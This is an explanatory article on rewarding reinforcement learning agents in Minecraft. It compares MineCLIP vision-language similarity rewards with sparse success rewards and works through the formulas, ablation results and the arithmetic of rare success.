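# Vision-language similarity rewards versus sparse success rewards for agents in open-ended worlds

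## Success rewards, similarity rewards and Minecraft tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The rules of chess define a result that can serve as the reward. Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and build whatever they like. It has no score to maximise, so researchers who want an agent to learn a task there have to supply the reward themselves.

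A sparse success reward is given only when the agent finishes the task. It is accurate, but an agent that never stumbles on a complete solution never receives it. A similarity reward is given at every step, based on how well the agent's recent view matches a written description of the goal. A vision-language model, a neural network that relates pictures to text, measures the match. This reward can be high even when the task is not done.

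Milking a cow in Minecraft shows how the two kinds of reward differ. The player walks up to a cow with an empty bucket in hand and presses the "use" button. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, made this one of the test tasks for MineDojo, their Minecraft-based simulator. Their agent starts with the bucket, and with cows, sheep and pigs nearby, so it must reach the right animal and use the bucket on it. An agent rewarded only for getting the milk begins by acting more or less at random, and may wander for a very long time without any sign that approaching the cow is better than approaching the pig. An agent rewarded for views that match the words "milk a cow" gets some guidance as soon as a cow comes on screen. But a good view of a cow already matches those words fairly well, so the agent may learn just to look at it. Fan and colleagues found that, with motionless targets such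 as a portal, one version of their reward could lead the agent to stare at the object without going up to it.

### How an agent learns from reward

An episode is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. During an episode the agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in the current image and a few other readings and outputs a probability for each possible action. In the milk experiment the agent had 89 actions. Of these, 81 turned the camera or left it still, six moved the body, and the other two were "use" and "attack".

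The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Fan and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. A reward of 1 at step 100 then adds 0.99^100, or about 0.37, to the return at the start of the episode, and the same reward at step 500 adds less than 0.01. Discounting gives the agent a reason to fetch the milk sooner, but it also means that a distant success adds almost nothing to that return.

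Policy-gradient methods adjust the network directly so as to raise the expected return. They make actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less probable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the adjustment, which is an average over the n steps in a batch of experience:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

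Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network, with weights θ, gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The advantage, $A_t$, estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. A positive advantage raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero leaves it unchanged.

Fan and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm proposed by Schulman and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, describes it as the most widely used on-policy algorithm, meaning one that learns from the current policy's own fresh experience. PPO runs the policy for a while, estimates the advantages, makes several passes of updates over the collected data, then discards the data and starts again. Because repeated updates on the same data can wreck a policy, PPO removes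 the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. With the common setting of 0.2, PPO gives no incentive to raise an action's probability from 0.10 to above 0.12 before the agent collects new data. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. Because plain PPO discards its data after each round, it learns from a rare, lucky success for only one round.

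### Rewards on completion and rewards along the way

A success-only reward is a sparse reward that is zero unless the agent completes the task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version for goal-directed tasks in which the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. If no episode in a batch succeeds, every return is zero, which gives the algorithm no basis for favoring one action over another.

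A dense reward can be non-zero at any step, before the agent has completed the task. Fan and colleagues wrote one by hand for the milk task, as a comparison for their learned reward:

$$r_t = 10\,\max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\ 0) + 200 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{milk collected})$$

In this formula, $d_t$ is the smallest distance to the cow that the agent has reached so far in the episode, and the last term is 200 when the agent collects the milk and 0 otherwise. An agent that closes the distance from 8 units to 3 earns 50. It cannot earn the same 50 again by backing off and returning, because only a new minimum counts. Adding an extra reward like this to the task's own reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents as a common approach to sparse rewards.

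The formula is short, but someone had to design it specifically for the milk task. The reward for hunting a cow needs different terms. The agent gets 5 for every valid hit, and the minimum distance resets after each hit because the cow runs away and the agent has to chase it. Both rewards also depend on a simulated laser sensor that returns the true type of the blocks in view, information that agents do not get under MineDojo's benchmark rules.

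A similarity reward is a dense reward that needs neither the custom formula nor the sensor. It uses a vision-language model's similarity score, which measures how well the agent's view matches the written goal.

### CLIP and the cosine between a picture and a sentence

The similarity scores in the Minecraft experiments go back to CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it from two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding. One can think of it as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and since pictures and sentences share the space, one can measure how nearly their arrows point the same way. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which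 is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings have three dimensions, and that the sentence "milk a cow" has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and a view of a cow has (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each vector has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8 divided by 9, or about 0.89. For a view of a bare hillside with the embedding (1, 2, −2), the sum is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the cosine is 0. An agent that earned the cosine as its reward would gain by turning from the hillside to the cow. Milk in the bucket would affect its reward only to the extent that it changed the picture. Real embeddings have many more dimensions; the image encoder that Fan and colleagues adapted from CLIP produces 512 numbers for each frame.

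The encoders learn useful directions through contrastive training. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of N pairs, computed the N × N cosines between its images and texts, and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosines of the N true pairs and lower the others. Their batch of 32,768 pairs gave more than a billion wrong combinations per step. For each image, training scaled the cosines, converted them into probabilities over the texts in the batch, and penalised the encoders when the true text got a low probability. It did the same for each text over the images.

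This penalty depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score in the batch would leave it unchanged. Training therefore rewards picking the best-fitting text out of many. It sets no cosine threshold above which a description counts as true, so a high cosine for "milk a cow" does not necessarily mean that a cow has been milked.

Even so, plain cosine similarity can train an agent on some tasks. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP without further training to reward a simulated humanoid robot, with single-sentence descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned five of eight tasks with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and doing the splits. Hands on hips reached 64%, while standing on one leg and crossing the arms stayed at 0%.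 These percentages are rough because a single rater, one of the authors, judged the results. The tasks also suit the method unusually well because each is a pose that a single picture can show for as long as the robot holds it, whereas an event such as filling a bucket is over in a moment.

Rocamonde and colleagues also found that a simulation's appearance affected whether CLIP rewards worked. In a standard task where a car has to climb out of a valley, they could not train an agent with the default line-drawing graphics. When they gave the mountain and the car realistic textures, agents succeeded every time under most reward settings. They concluded that the scene has to resemble the photographs CLIP learned from. Minecraft's square-edged animals don't look like those photographs, which is one reason Fan and colleagues trained their own model, MineCLIP, on narrated Minecraft videos.

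### The MineDojo tasks

A MineDojo agent perceives the game mainly through first-person images, as a human player does, and the simulator can add readings such as its inventory, health, position and immediately surrounding blocks. Fan and colleagues defined two large sets of tasks for it, 1,581 programmatic and 1,560 creative. Together with one special task, defeating the game's final dragon, they make up the 3,142 that MineDojo's *Benchmarking Suite* page reports. (The released software package lists a few fewer.)

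Each programmatic task has a goal in English, a set of starting conditions and a success check, which is a function that takes the simulator's internal state and returns 1 or 0. For milk, MineDojo's documentation gives the goal as "obtain milk from a cow" and adds two lines of guidance about finding a cow and right-clicking it with an empty bucket. The four task categories are survival, harvesting, crafting ever better tools, and combat. Fan and colleagues generated the tasks from templates by varying the target, the starting inventory and the surroundings. These variations affect difficulty a good deal. For example, wool is fairly easy to get for an agent that starts with shears and a sheep nearby, but much harder for one that must first make the shears and search for a sheep.

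A creative task has a goal in English and starting conditions but no success check. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of these tasks, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and had the language model GPT-3 propose the remaining 302. One creative task is "Build a haunted house with zombie inside", and it is not obvious how to detect a haunted house from the simulator's state.

Success checks are easier to write than dense rewards. According to MineDojo's *Task Customization* page, a user can define a new harvesting task by naming the items to obtain. Fan and colleagues supplied hand-written dense rewards for only a small subset of the programmatic tasks, citing the effort of crafting them, and supplied none for the creative tasks. A reward specified in language is attractive because every task in the collection already has an English goal. A single model that scores views against sentences could in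 principle provide a dense reward for all of them, including the creative tasks, which have no other reward, and each new task would need only a new sentence.

### Items, animals, places and buildings

Fan and colleagues trained agents on twelve tasks of four kinds, and success in one kind is weak evidence about another. Only two, milking a cow and shearing a sheep, are item-acquisition tasks, which the agent completes when a named item enters its inventory. In six others the agent must kill a creature, in two it must find a place, and in two it must alter its surroundings by digging a hole or laying carpet.

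The success check for an item-acquisition task is exact, but the decisive event may be barely visible on screen. A cow, for example, looks the same before and after milking. The check for killing an animal or monster is equally exact, and the video also shows the agent chasing the target and striking it, often several times. Hunting therefore provides more visual evidence for a similarity score, so a good result on hunting cows does not show whether the same reward would teach milking.

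Finding a place is closer to what a similarity score measures, since an agent that has reached the ocean generally has it in view. The difficulty is in checking success, because Minecraft generates its worlds at random and the simulator holds no list of where the oceans and portals are. Searching every block would take too much computation, so Fan and colleagues classed these tasks as creative and used MineCLIP to judge whether the agent had succeeded. They compared its judgments with human labels on 200 trajectories per task and found close agreement, but the reported success rates still depend on the same model that supplied the agent's training reward.

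Building tasks are the hardest to judge. MineRL's documentation describes one from BASALT, a separate Minecraft competition, in which the agent has to make a "beautiful waterfall" and end the episode once it has a nice view. Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP as a judge of construction on 50 YouTube clips per task. They measured its agreement with people by the F1 score, which reaches 100 only when the model labels every success and failure correctly. Of the two versions they tested, the one that did better on most of these tasks scored 91.4 on building a fence, 78.7 on a farm and 63.7 on a house. The clips showed human players, so these scores don't measure how accurately MineCLIP would judge agents that are rewarded for fooling it.

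## How a similarity score is turned into a reward

MineCLIP compares a sentence with a short video clip and produces a similarity score. To turn that score into a reward, a researcher has to choose which other sentences to compare the goal with, where to set zero, and whether to reward a high score or a rising one. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the success rate on hunting a cow ranged from 0% to 83.5% depending on these choices, with the same model producing the scores each time.

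### Training on narrated videos

Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, about 33 years of footage with 2.2 billion words of transcript. They searched the transcripts for the names of the game's creatures, blocks and items. They cut out a passage of 16 to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) around each match, picked a random moment while the narrator was speaking it, and took 8 to 16 seconds of video around that moment. This gave them 640,000 pairs of clip and text without any labelling by hand.

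What players say is only loosely matched to what is on screen. A player may talk about milk while walking through a forest, or milk a cow while talking about something else. The pairs also don't mark when a task is complete. The model can learn only which sights tend to go with which words.

Training followed CLIP's contrastive method, with video clips in place of still images. Fan and colleagues started from CLIP's published weights and trained only the last two layers of its image and text encoders, plus new parts that handle time. They went through the data twice on a machine with eight GPUs. Most of the encoders' weights therefore still come from CLIP's training on ordinary internet pictures.

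### From 16 frames to one score

At each step, MineCLIP takes the agent's latest 16 frames, each 160 by 256 pixels. The image encoder $\phi_I$ turns every frame into an embedding. A temporal aggregator $\phi_a$ then combines the 16 embeddings into one for the whole clip, and the text encoder $\phi_G$ turns the goal G into an embedding of the same length. The score is their cosine, multiplied by a scaling factor c:

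$$v_t = \phi_a\big(\phi_I(x_{t-15}), \dots, \phi_I(x_t)\big), \qquad S_t(G) = c\,\cos\big(v_t,\ \phi_G(G)\big)$$

Fan and colleagues built two aggregators. One averages the 16 embeddings. It is fast but loses the order of the frames, so a clip of an agent walking up to a cow gets the same embedding as that clip played backwards. The other is a two-layer transformer, which uses attention to weigh the frames against one another before combining them and can take their order into account. The transformer did much better on the four animal tasks, but not on every task.

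The model's input frames are spaced differently in training than when it scores the agent. In training, the 16 frames were spread evenly over 8 to 16 seconds of video, roughly half a second to a second apart. The agent's frames are consecutive. Minecraft runs at 20 ticks a second, so at one step per tick the agent's window would cover less than a second, which is too short to show a walk up to a cow.

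### From scores to a probability

Because a single score has no threshold for a true match, Fan and colleagues also scored the same clip against negative prompts, which are descriptions of other tasks. If the goal is "shear a sheep", the negative prompts may include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The goal's share is

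$$P_{G,t} = \frac{e^{S_t(G)}}{e^{S_t(G)} + \sum_{G^-} e^{S_t(G^-)}}$$

where the sum runs over the negative prompts. With N prompts in all, a clip that fits every one of them equally well gives the goal a probability of 1/N.

P is a probability only in the sense that it describes how MineCLIP would classify the clip if exactly one of the N sentences had to be right. Because "none of these" is not an option, the probabilities add up to 1 even for a clip of a bare hillside that matches none of the sentences.

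Fan and colleagues tried three ways of paying the agent from P:

$$\text{DIRECT-Naive:}\quad r_t = P_{G,t}$$

$$\text{DIRECT:}\quad r_t = \max\left(P_{G,t} - \tfrac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

$$\text{DELTA:}\quad r_t = P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}$$

DIRECT-Naive uses the probability itself as the reward. DIRECT subtracts the value that pure guessing would give and gives no reward below it, on the grounds that such low probabilities are too uncertain to use. DELTA uses the change in probability since the last step, so the reward can be negative. Fan and colleagues introduced DELTA to stop agents from staring at motionless targets, since a steady stare gets no reward.

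Suppose the goal is "milk a cow" and there are three negative prompts, so 1/N is 0.25. Suppose also that the scaling factor c is 100, so a cosine of 0.24 becomes a score of 24. The invented scores below are for four successive moments.

| What the agent sees | "milk a cow" | "hunt a cow" | "shear a sheep" | "hunt a sheep" | P, also the DIRECT-Naive reward | DIRECT | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
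| Bare hillside | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0.25 | 0 | – |
| A cow comes into view | 26 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 0.44 | 0.19 | +0.19 |
| The same view of the cow | 26 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0 |
| The cow leaves, a sheep appears | 24 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.38 |

In the second row P is e²⁶ / (2e²⁶ + 2e²⁴), or about 0.44, though the agent has collected no milk in this or any of the other three rows. The cosine has risen by only 0.02, but the scaling turns that into a large change in probability. P stays below one half because a view of a cow fits "Hunt a cow" and the milking prompt equally well. It can exceed one half only if the clip shows something that belongs to milking and not to hunting. The bucket might be enough, but the agent has it from the start, so it may be on screen before the agent has done anything.

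### What the ablation shows

Fan and colleagues compared the three formulas in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system and keeps the rest. They used the attention version of MineCLIP, and the agents also received a reward for completing the task. The figures are percentages of successful episodes, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each, and the number after ± is the spread between runs.

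| Task | DIRECT | DIRECT-Naive | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 5.2 |
| Hunt cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Shear sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 1.5 |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The result for hunting a cow is unlikely to be luck. The milking result is less certain, since a spread of 37 points over three runs means at least one run went far worse than the average. Results on both sheep tasks stayed low even with DIRECT.

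DIRECT-Naive is DIRECT without the subtraction of 1/N and the cut at zero. In the example above, DIRECT-Naive gives the agent a reward of 0.25 at every step for looking at a bare hillside. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to a return of as much as 25 for doing nothing useful, and the agent stops receiving the reward if it finishes the task. Rocamonde and colleagues guarded against the opposite problem in CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The episode normally ends when the pole falls, so an agent could learn to balance the pole from any reward that is always positive, whatever it measures. They removed the early ending to make the test fair.

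A probability is well calibrated if, among all the clips that receive 0.7, about 70% show the thing described. The ablation did not measure calibration, but it does show that MineCLIP's P cannot safely be used directly as a measure of success, because its value for an irrelevant scene is well above zero and depends on the number of prompts in the list. The choice of which value of P earns zero reward can determine whether the agent learns.

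But the offset cannot be the whole explanation, because any constant cancels out in DELTA, which also failed. The cut at zero may matter more than the subtraction. DELTA still rewards and penalizes the agent for changes in P below the guessing level, where P may be mostly noise. It also penalizes the agent when a cow wanders off, even if the agent did nothing to cause it. The experiment changed the subtraction and the cut together, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

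Based on these results, Fan and colleagues used DIRECT for the animal and monster tasks, and DELTA for finding a portal or an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. The ablation figures cover only the animals, so the evidence for using DELTA with motionless targets is their description of how the agents behaved.

The missing zero point also matters when MineCLIP is used to judge success. Fan and colleagues averaged the rewards over each trajectory and compared the average with a cut-off. To set the cut-off, they sorted the averages of 200 trajectories, half of them successes, into two clusters and took the midpoint between the cluster centres. They then measured agreement with human labels on the same 200 trajectories. Judging a new task this way requires example successes and failures to set the cut-off, as well as a new sentence describing the task.

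### More negative prompts, or none

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RL-GPT*, used the DIRECT formula with a longer list. In their system a language model writes code for the parts of a Minecraft task that are easy to program, and reinforcement learning handles the rest. They took 31 negative prompts from MineDojo's programmatic tasks, which makes the reward

$$r_t = \max\left(P_{G,t} - \tfrac{1}{32},\ 0\right)$$

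A longer list makes it less likely that the goal ranks first merely because the alternatives fit badly. It also changes the size of the reward, even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. If one of the 31 negative prompts also scored 26 for the cow view in the example, and the other 30 scored 24, P would fall from 0.44 to 0.17 and the reward from 0.19 to 0.13. If five more of the negative prompts were about cows and also scored 26, the reward would drop to about 0.07.

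Liu and colleagues combined this reward with a second dense reward for approaching the target, based on the simulator's laser sensor. They added dense rewards to milking and shearing because the animal is small in the scene and an agent that moves at random rarely runs into it. Because the two dense rewards were used together, the system's success rates don't show what the 31 prompts contributed.

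A year earlier, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, had done without negative prompts altogether. Their agent, DECKARD, follows a language model's guess about which items it needs in order to craft which others, and trains a separate policy for each item that it has to collect. They averaged MineCLIP's raw score over the last 50 steps, subtracted 21 and multiplied the rest by 0.005:

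$$r_t = 0.005\,\max\big(0,\ \bar{S}_t - 21\big)$$

DECKARD receives the similarity reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. An averaged score of 25 gives a reward of 0.02. The agent also receives a reward of 1 when the target item enters its inventory.

The rule on new maxima stops the agent from collecting reward indefinitely by staring, or by looking away and back again, but the total can still be sizeable. Suppose the rule applies to the averaged score, and the raw score jumps from 21 to 25 and stays there. The 50-step average then rises by 0.08 at each step and sets 50 new maxima in a row. Because the formula gives reward for the full amount above 21 each time, not just the increase, the agent collects about 0.51, half the value of the item itself, before the same view stops producing reward.

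The offset of 21 serves the same purpose as 1/N in DIRECT, but someone has to choose it. An offset that works for one goal may be too low for another whose sentence scores well on almost any scene. Nottingham and colleagues trained all their agents with this reward, so their comparisons don't show how much the formula helped.

### Comparing with the starting scene

Robotics researchers have also tried comparing the current view with the view at the start of the episode. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) introduced a framework called ZeST for specifying robot tasks with models that had no training on those tasks. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, wrote its score for CLIP as the product of two differences:

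$$r_t = \big(\phi_I(x_t) - \phi_I(x_0)\big)\cdot\big(\phi_G(G) - \phi_G(G_0)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the first image of the episode and $G_0$ describes the opposite action, such as opening a microwave when the goal is to close it. The subtraction removes much of what the two images share, such as the kitchen, and what the two sentences share, such as the microwave. The reward is zero at the start and grows when the image changes in the direction in which the sentences differ. A robot that has closed the door keeps receiving reward while it stands still, because each image is compared with the first one. DELTA, which compares with the previous step, would give it no further reward.

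*Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* reported a 14-fold improvement over random guessing in tests on choosing the right goal from a set of candidates. Its scores also served as rewards in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, and the resulting policies beat plain imitation of those recordings. But an agent that learns offline cannot seek out new situations in which the score is wrong. The scores were also sensitive to objects blocking the view, so the researchers often had to remove the robot's arm from the image. Rocamonde and colleagues add that this work had only limited success when the goal was a sentence rather than an image.

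Adeniji and colleagues plotted ZeST and the scores of two video-language models over expert episodes of simulated robot tabletop tasks. The curves were very noisy and did not rise smoothly towards the end. They concluded that training directly on these scores was unlikely to give stable results, and used language rewards only to pretrain an agent, which then learned each task from a hand-written reward. During pretraining, they gave the language reward a weight of 0.1 and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations a weight of 0.9.

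Another experiment used lines of Shakespeare as the instructions. Without the exploration bonus, agents first trained on Shakespeare later learned to pick up a cup about as well as agents first trained on relevant instructions. With the bonus, the agents trained on relevant instructions did much better. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practising on varied rewards, whatever the words mean.

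### Projecting onto the line between two sentences

Rocamonde and colleagues used a neutral sentence as the point of comparison. Their baseline for the humanoid robot was simply "a humanoid robot", against a goal such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let **g** and **b** be the embeddings of the goal and the baseline, and **s** the embedding of the current image, all scaled to length 1. Goal-baseline regularisation moves **s** some of the way towards its nearest point on the line L through **b** and **g**, and then measures how far the result is from the goal:

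$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\,\big\|^2$$

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. At α = 1 the reward depends only on the position along the line.

Suppose the goal is (0, 1, 0), the baseline is (1, 0, 0), and the third number records the background. Two images of the same kneeling robot against different backgrounds might be (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their cosines with the goal are 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent could gain 0.2 by changing the background. At α = 1 the rewards are 0.96 and 0.99, which reduces that gain to 0.03. However, the line between the goal and baseline sentences may leave out something that matters, so the researchers treated α as a setting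 to tune.

In CartPole, the plain cosine similarity already peaked where the pole stood upright, and the projection made little difference. It helped more in the car-and-valley task. With the realistic textures, a stronger projection made the reward curve resemble the slope of the hill. The projection did not improve results on the three humanoid tasks that had failed or partly failed with the plain cosine, and values of α above 0.2 made them worse.

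To compare reward functions without training a new agent each time, they had a person label images as showing the goal or not. From the labels they computed the EPIC distance, which for tasks of this kind is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the labels. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 when the two are unrelated. For the kneeling task the projection lowered the distance for all the model sizes they tried, and most for the small ones.

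Model size had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the robot to kneel with rewards from four CLIP models. The three smaller models gave a success rate of 0% and the largest gave 100%, although the reward itself, measured by EPIC distance, improved gradually from model to model. The success rates come from two training runs per model on one pose, so the model size at which success jumps is uncertain. Appearance mattered here too. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the largest model reached only 36%. Realistic colours raised that to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%.

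MineCLIP's image encoder is smaller than two of the encoders whose rewards failed to train a humanoid to kneel, yet its rewards helped Minecraft agents hunt cows. Training on footage of the game probably made up for some of the difference in size. The comparison is rough because the Minecraft agents also received a reward for success and the humanoid did not.

### The cost of a score at every step

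A hand-written reward takes a few arithmetic operations, but MineCLIP has 150 million parameters and must compute a new score after every action. To reduce the computation, Fan and colleagues computed the goal's text embedding once and stored it, since the goal does not change during a task. They also used MineCLIP's frozen image encoder to process the agent's visual input, so one pass over a frame serves both the policy and the reward.

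The largest reduction in computation comes from the overlap between successive clips. The 16-frame window moves forward one frame at a time, so it shares 15 frames with the previous window. Because the image encoder handles each frame separately, the system can store those results and encode only the new frame. An episode of 1,000 steps then needs about 1,000 passes through the image encoder instead of 16,000. Only the small aggregator has to run on the full window at every step. A video network that processed all the frames together would have to reprocess all 16 each time.

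Rocamonde and colleagues could postpone the scoring because their learning algorithms store past experience and reuse it. They scored images in large batches, up to 3,200 at a time for the humanoid, spread over four GPUs. PPO doesn't store past experience, so Fan and colleagues looked for another way to get more out of each score, which took a lot of compute. They used self-imitation learning, which stores good episodes and trains the policy to imitate them at regular intervals. They stored every successful episode, along with any whose return was far above the stored average, though the imitation phase drew on the latter less often. In their tests, self-imitation greatly improved the stability and speed of learning. It can also preserve an episode in which the agent earned a high similarity reward without doing the task.

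### Jerky motion

Early in training, an agent under PPO picks its actions largely at random. In MineDojo, one action can swing the camera by up to 60 degrees, and the next can swing it back. The resulting video looks nothing like the smooth play on YouTube, and Fan and colleagues found that the quality of MineCLIP's reward deteriorated significantly. This happens when the agent most needs guidance. The jitter also interferes with tasks that require several attacks in a row.

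Their remedy was an extra penalty during training. For a window W of consecutive steps, it compares the current action probabilities $\pi_t$ with those at the earlier steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i=1}^{|W|-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{t-|W|+i}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. Fan and colleagues used a window of three steps and a weight of 10⁻⁷. The penalty discourages a policy from preferring one action now and a very different one a moment later. It has no direct effect on jitter that comes from chance alone. For example, a policy that gives all 89 actions the same probability at every step incurs no penalty, even though its camera still moves at random.

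DECKARD applies its 50-step average to the score rather than the motion. A single misleading clip shifts the average by only a fiftieth of that clip's error, but a real improvement takes 50 steps to show up in full.

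## When a success-only reward teaches the agent and when it does not

For the milk task, a success-only reward is a line of code that checks the inventory for milk. It needs no negative prompts, offset or smoothing. But the agent has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything from the reward.

### Why a batch of failures teaches nothing

When no episode in a batch ends with milk, every return is 0 and so is their average, which makes every advantage 0. An episode in which the agent stood next to the cow holding the bucket then has the same effect on the update as one in which it fell into a ravine.

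Many algorithms estimate the average return with a second neural network, the value function. Its predictions are arbitrary before training, so the advantages in a batch of failures are noise instead of exact zeros, and this noise can harm learning. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, started the value function at zero, which seemed to prevent destructive updates early in training. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, did the same after noticing that large random predictions could delay learning. Both groups were training agents to find diamonds in Minecraft.

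Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a value function. The agent attempts the same task G times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta}$$

Here std is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method in Minecraft with groups of four attempts. If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. If all four fail or all four succeed, every advantage is 0, so the agent learns the most from tasks it completes about half the time.

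### The arithmetic of rare success

Suppose that milking a cow takes three steps: finding the cow, getting close enough, and using the bucket on it. If an untrained agent manages each step 10% of the time once it has done the one before, it completes the task in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of its episodes. The chance that 1,000 episodes contain no success is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the agent needs about 3,000 episodes.

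| Chance of success per episode | Chance of no success in 1,000 episodes | Chance that a group of four has both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically 0% | 34% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.04% |

A single success isn't enough to identify which actions led to it. The reward arrives at the end, and a simple update raises the probability of every action in that episode, including the mistakes. It takes many successes to show which actions they have in common.

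If we add a reward for the first step, the agent collects it in about 100 of its first 1,000 episodes, which is plenty to learn from. If it learns to find the cow 90% of the time, its chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, even though it is no better at the other two steps. It also gets close to the cow in about 90 episodes per 1,000 instead of 10, so it would now collect a reward for the second step often enough to learn from it.

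### How high the starting rate has to be

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the starting success rate in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They asked language models to produce a specific film quotation word for word and rewarded them only when they did. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained a second version of each model on the quotation, so the same model could start from two success rates.

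| Model | Original: before → after | With practice: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

The versions trained to avoid the quotation all started at 0% and stayed there. The largest model in the table started at 0% and failed, while a much smaller one started at 8% and succeeded, so size did not make up for having no initial successes.

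These numbers do not establish a universal starting success rate above which a success-only reward works. On a single competition maths problem, another model started at 3.9%, slightly above the rate from which Qwen2-7B mastered the quotation, but a success-only reward raised it only to 10.2%. The same model reached 92.2% when a second language model gave partial credit for five intermediate results, though the researchers knew the solution and could choose those results to fit it. On the quotation task, partial credit for near misses raised Qwen3-1.7B to almost 50%. For the version that had already practised, partial credit did worse than the success-only reward, probably because a nearly correct quotation received almost as much reward as a correct one.

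A success-only reward had similarly uneven results for a video model. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to generate videos of puzzles being solved, and a program checked each video against the puzzle's rules. The model had first learned from 10,000 worked examples of each type of puzzle. With a binary reward for a correct solution, its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, where the player joins pairs of coloured dots without crossing lines, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

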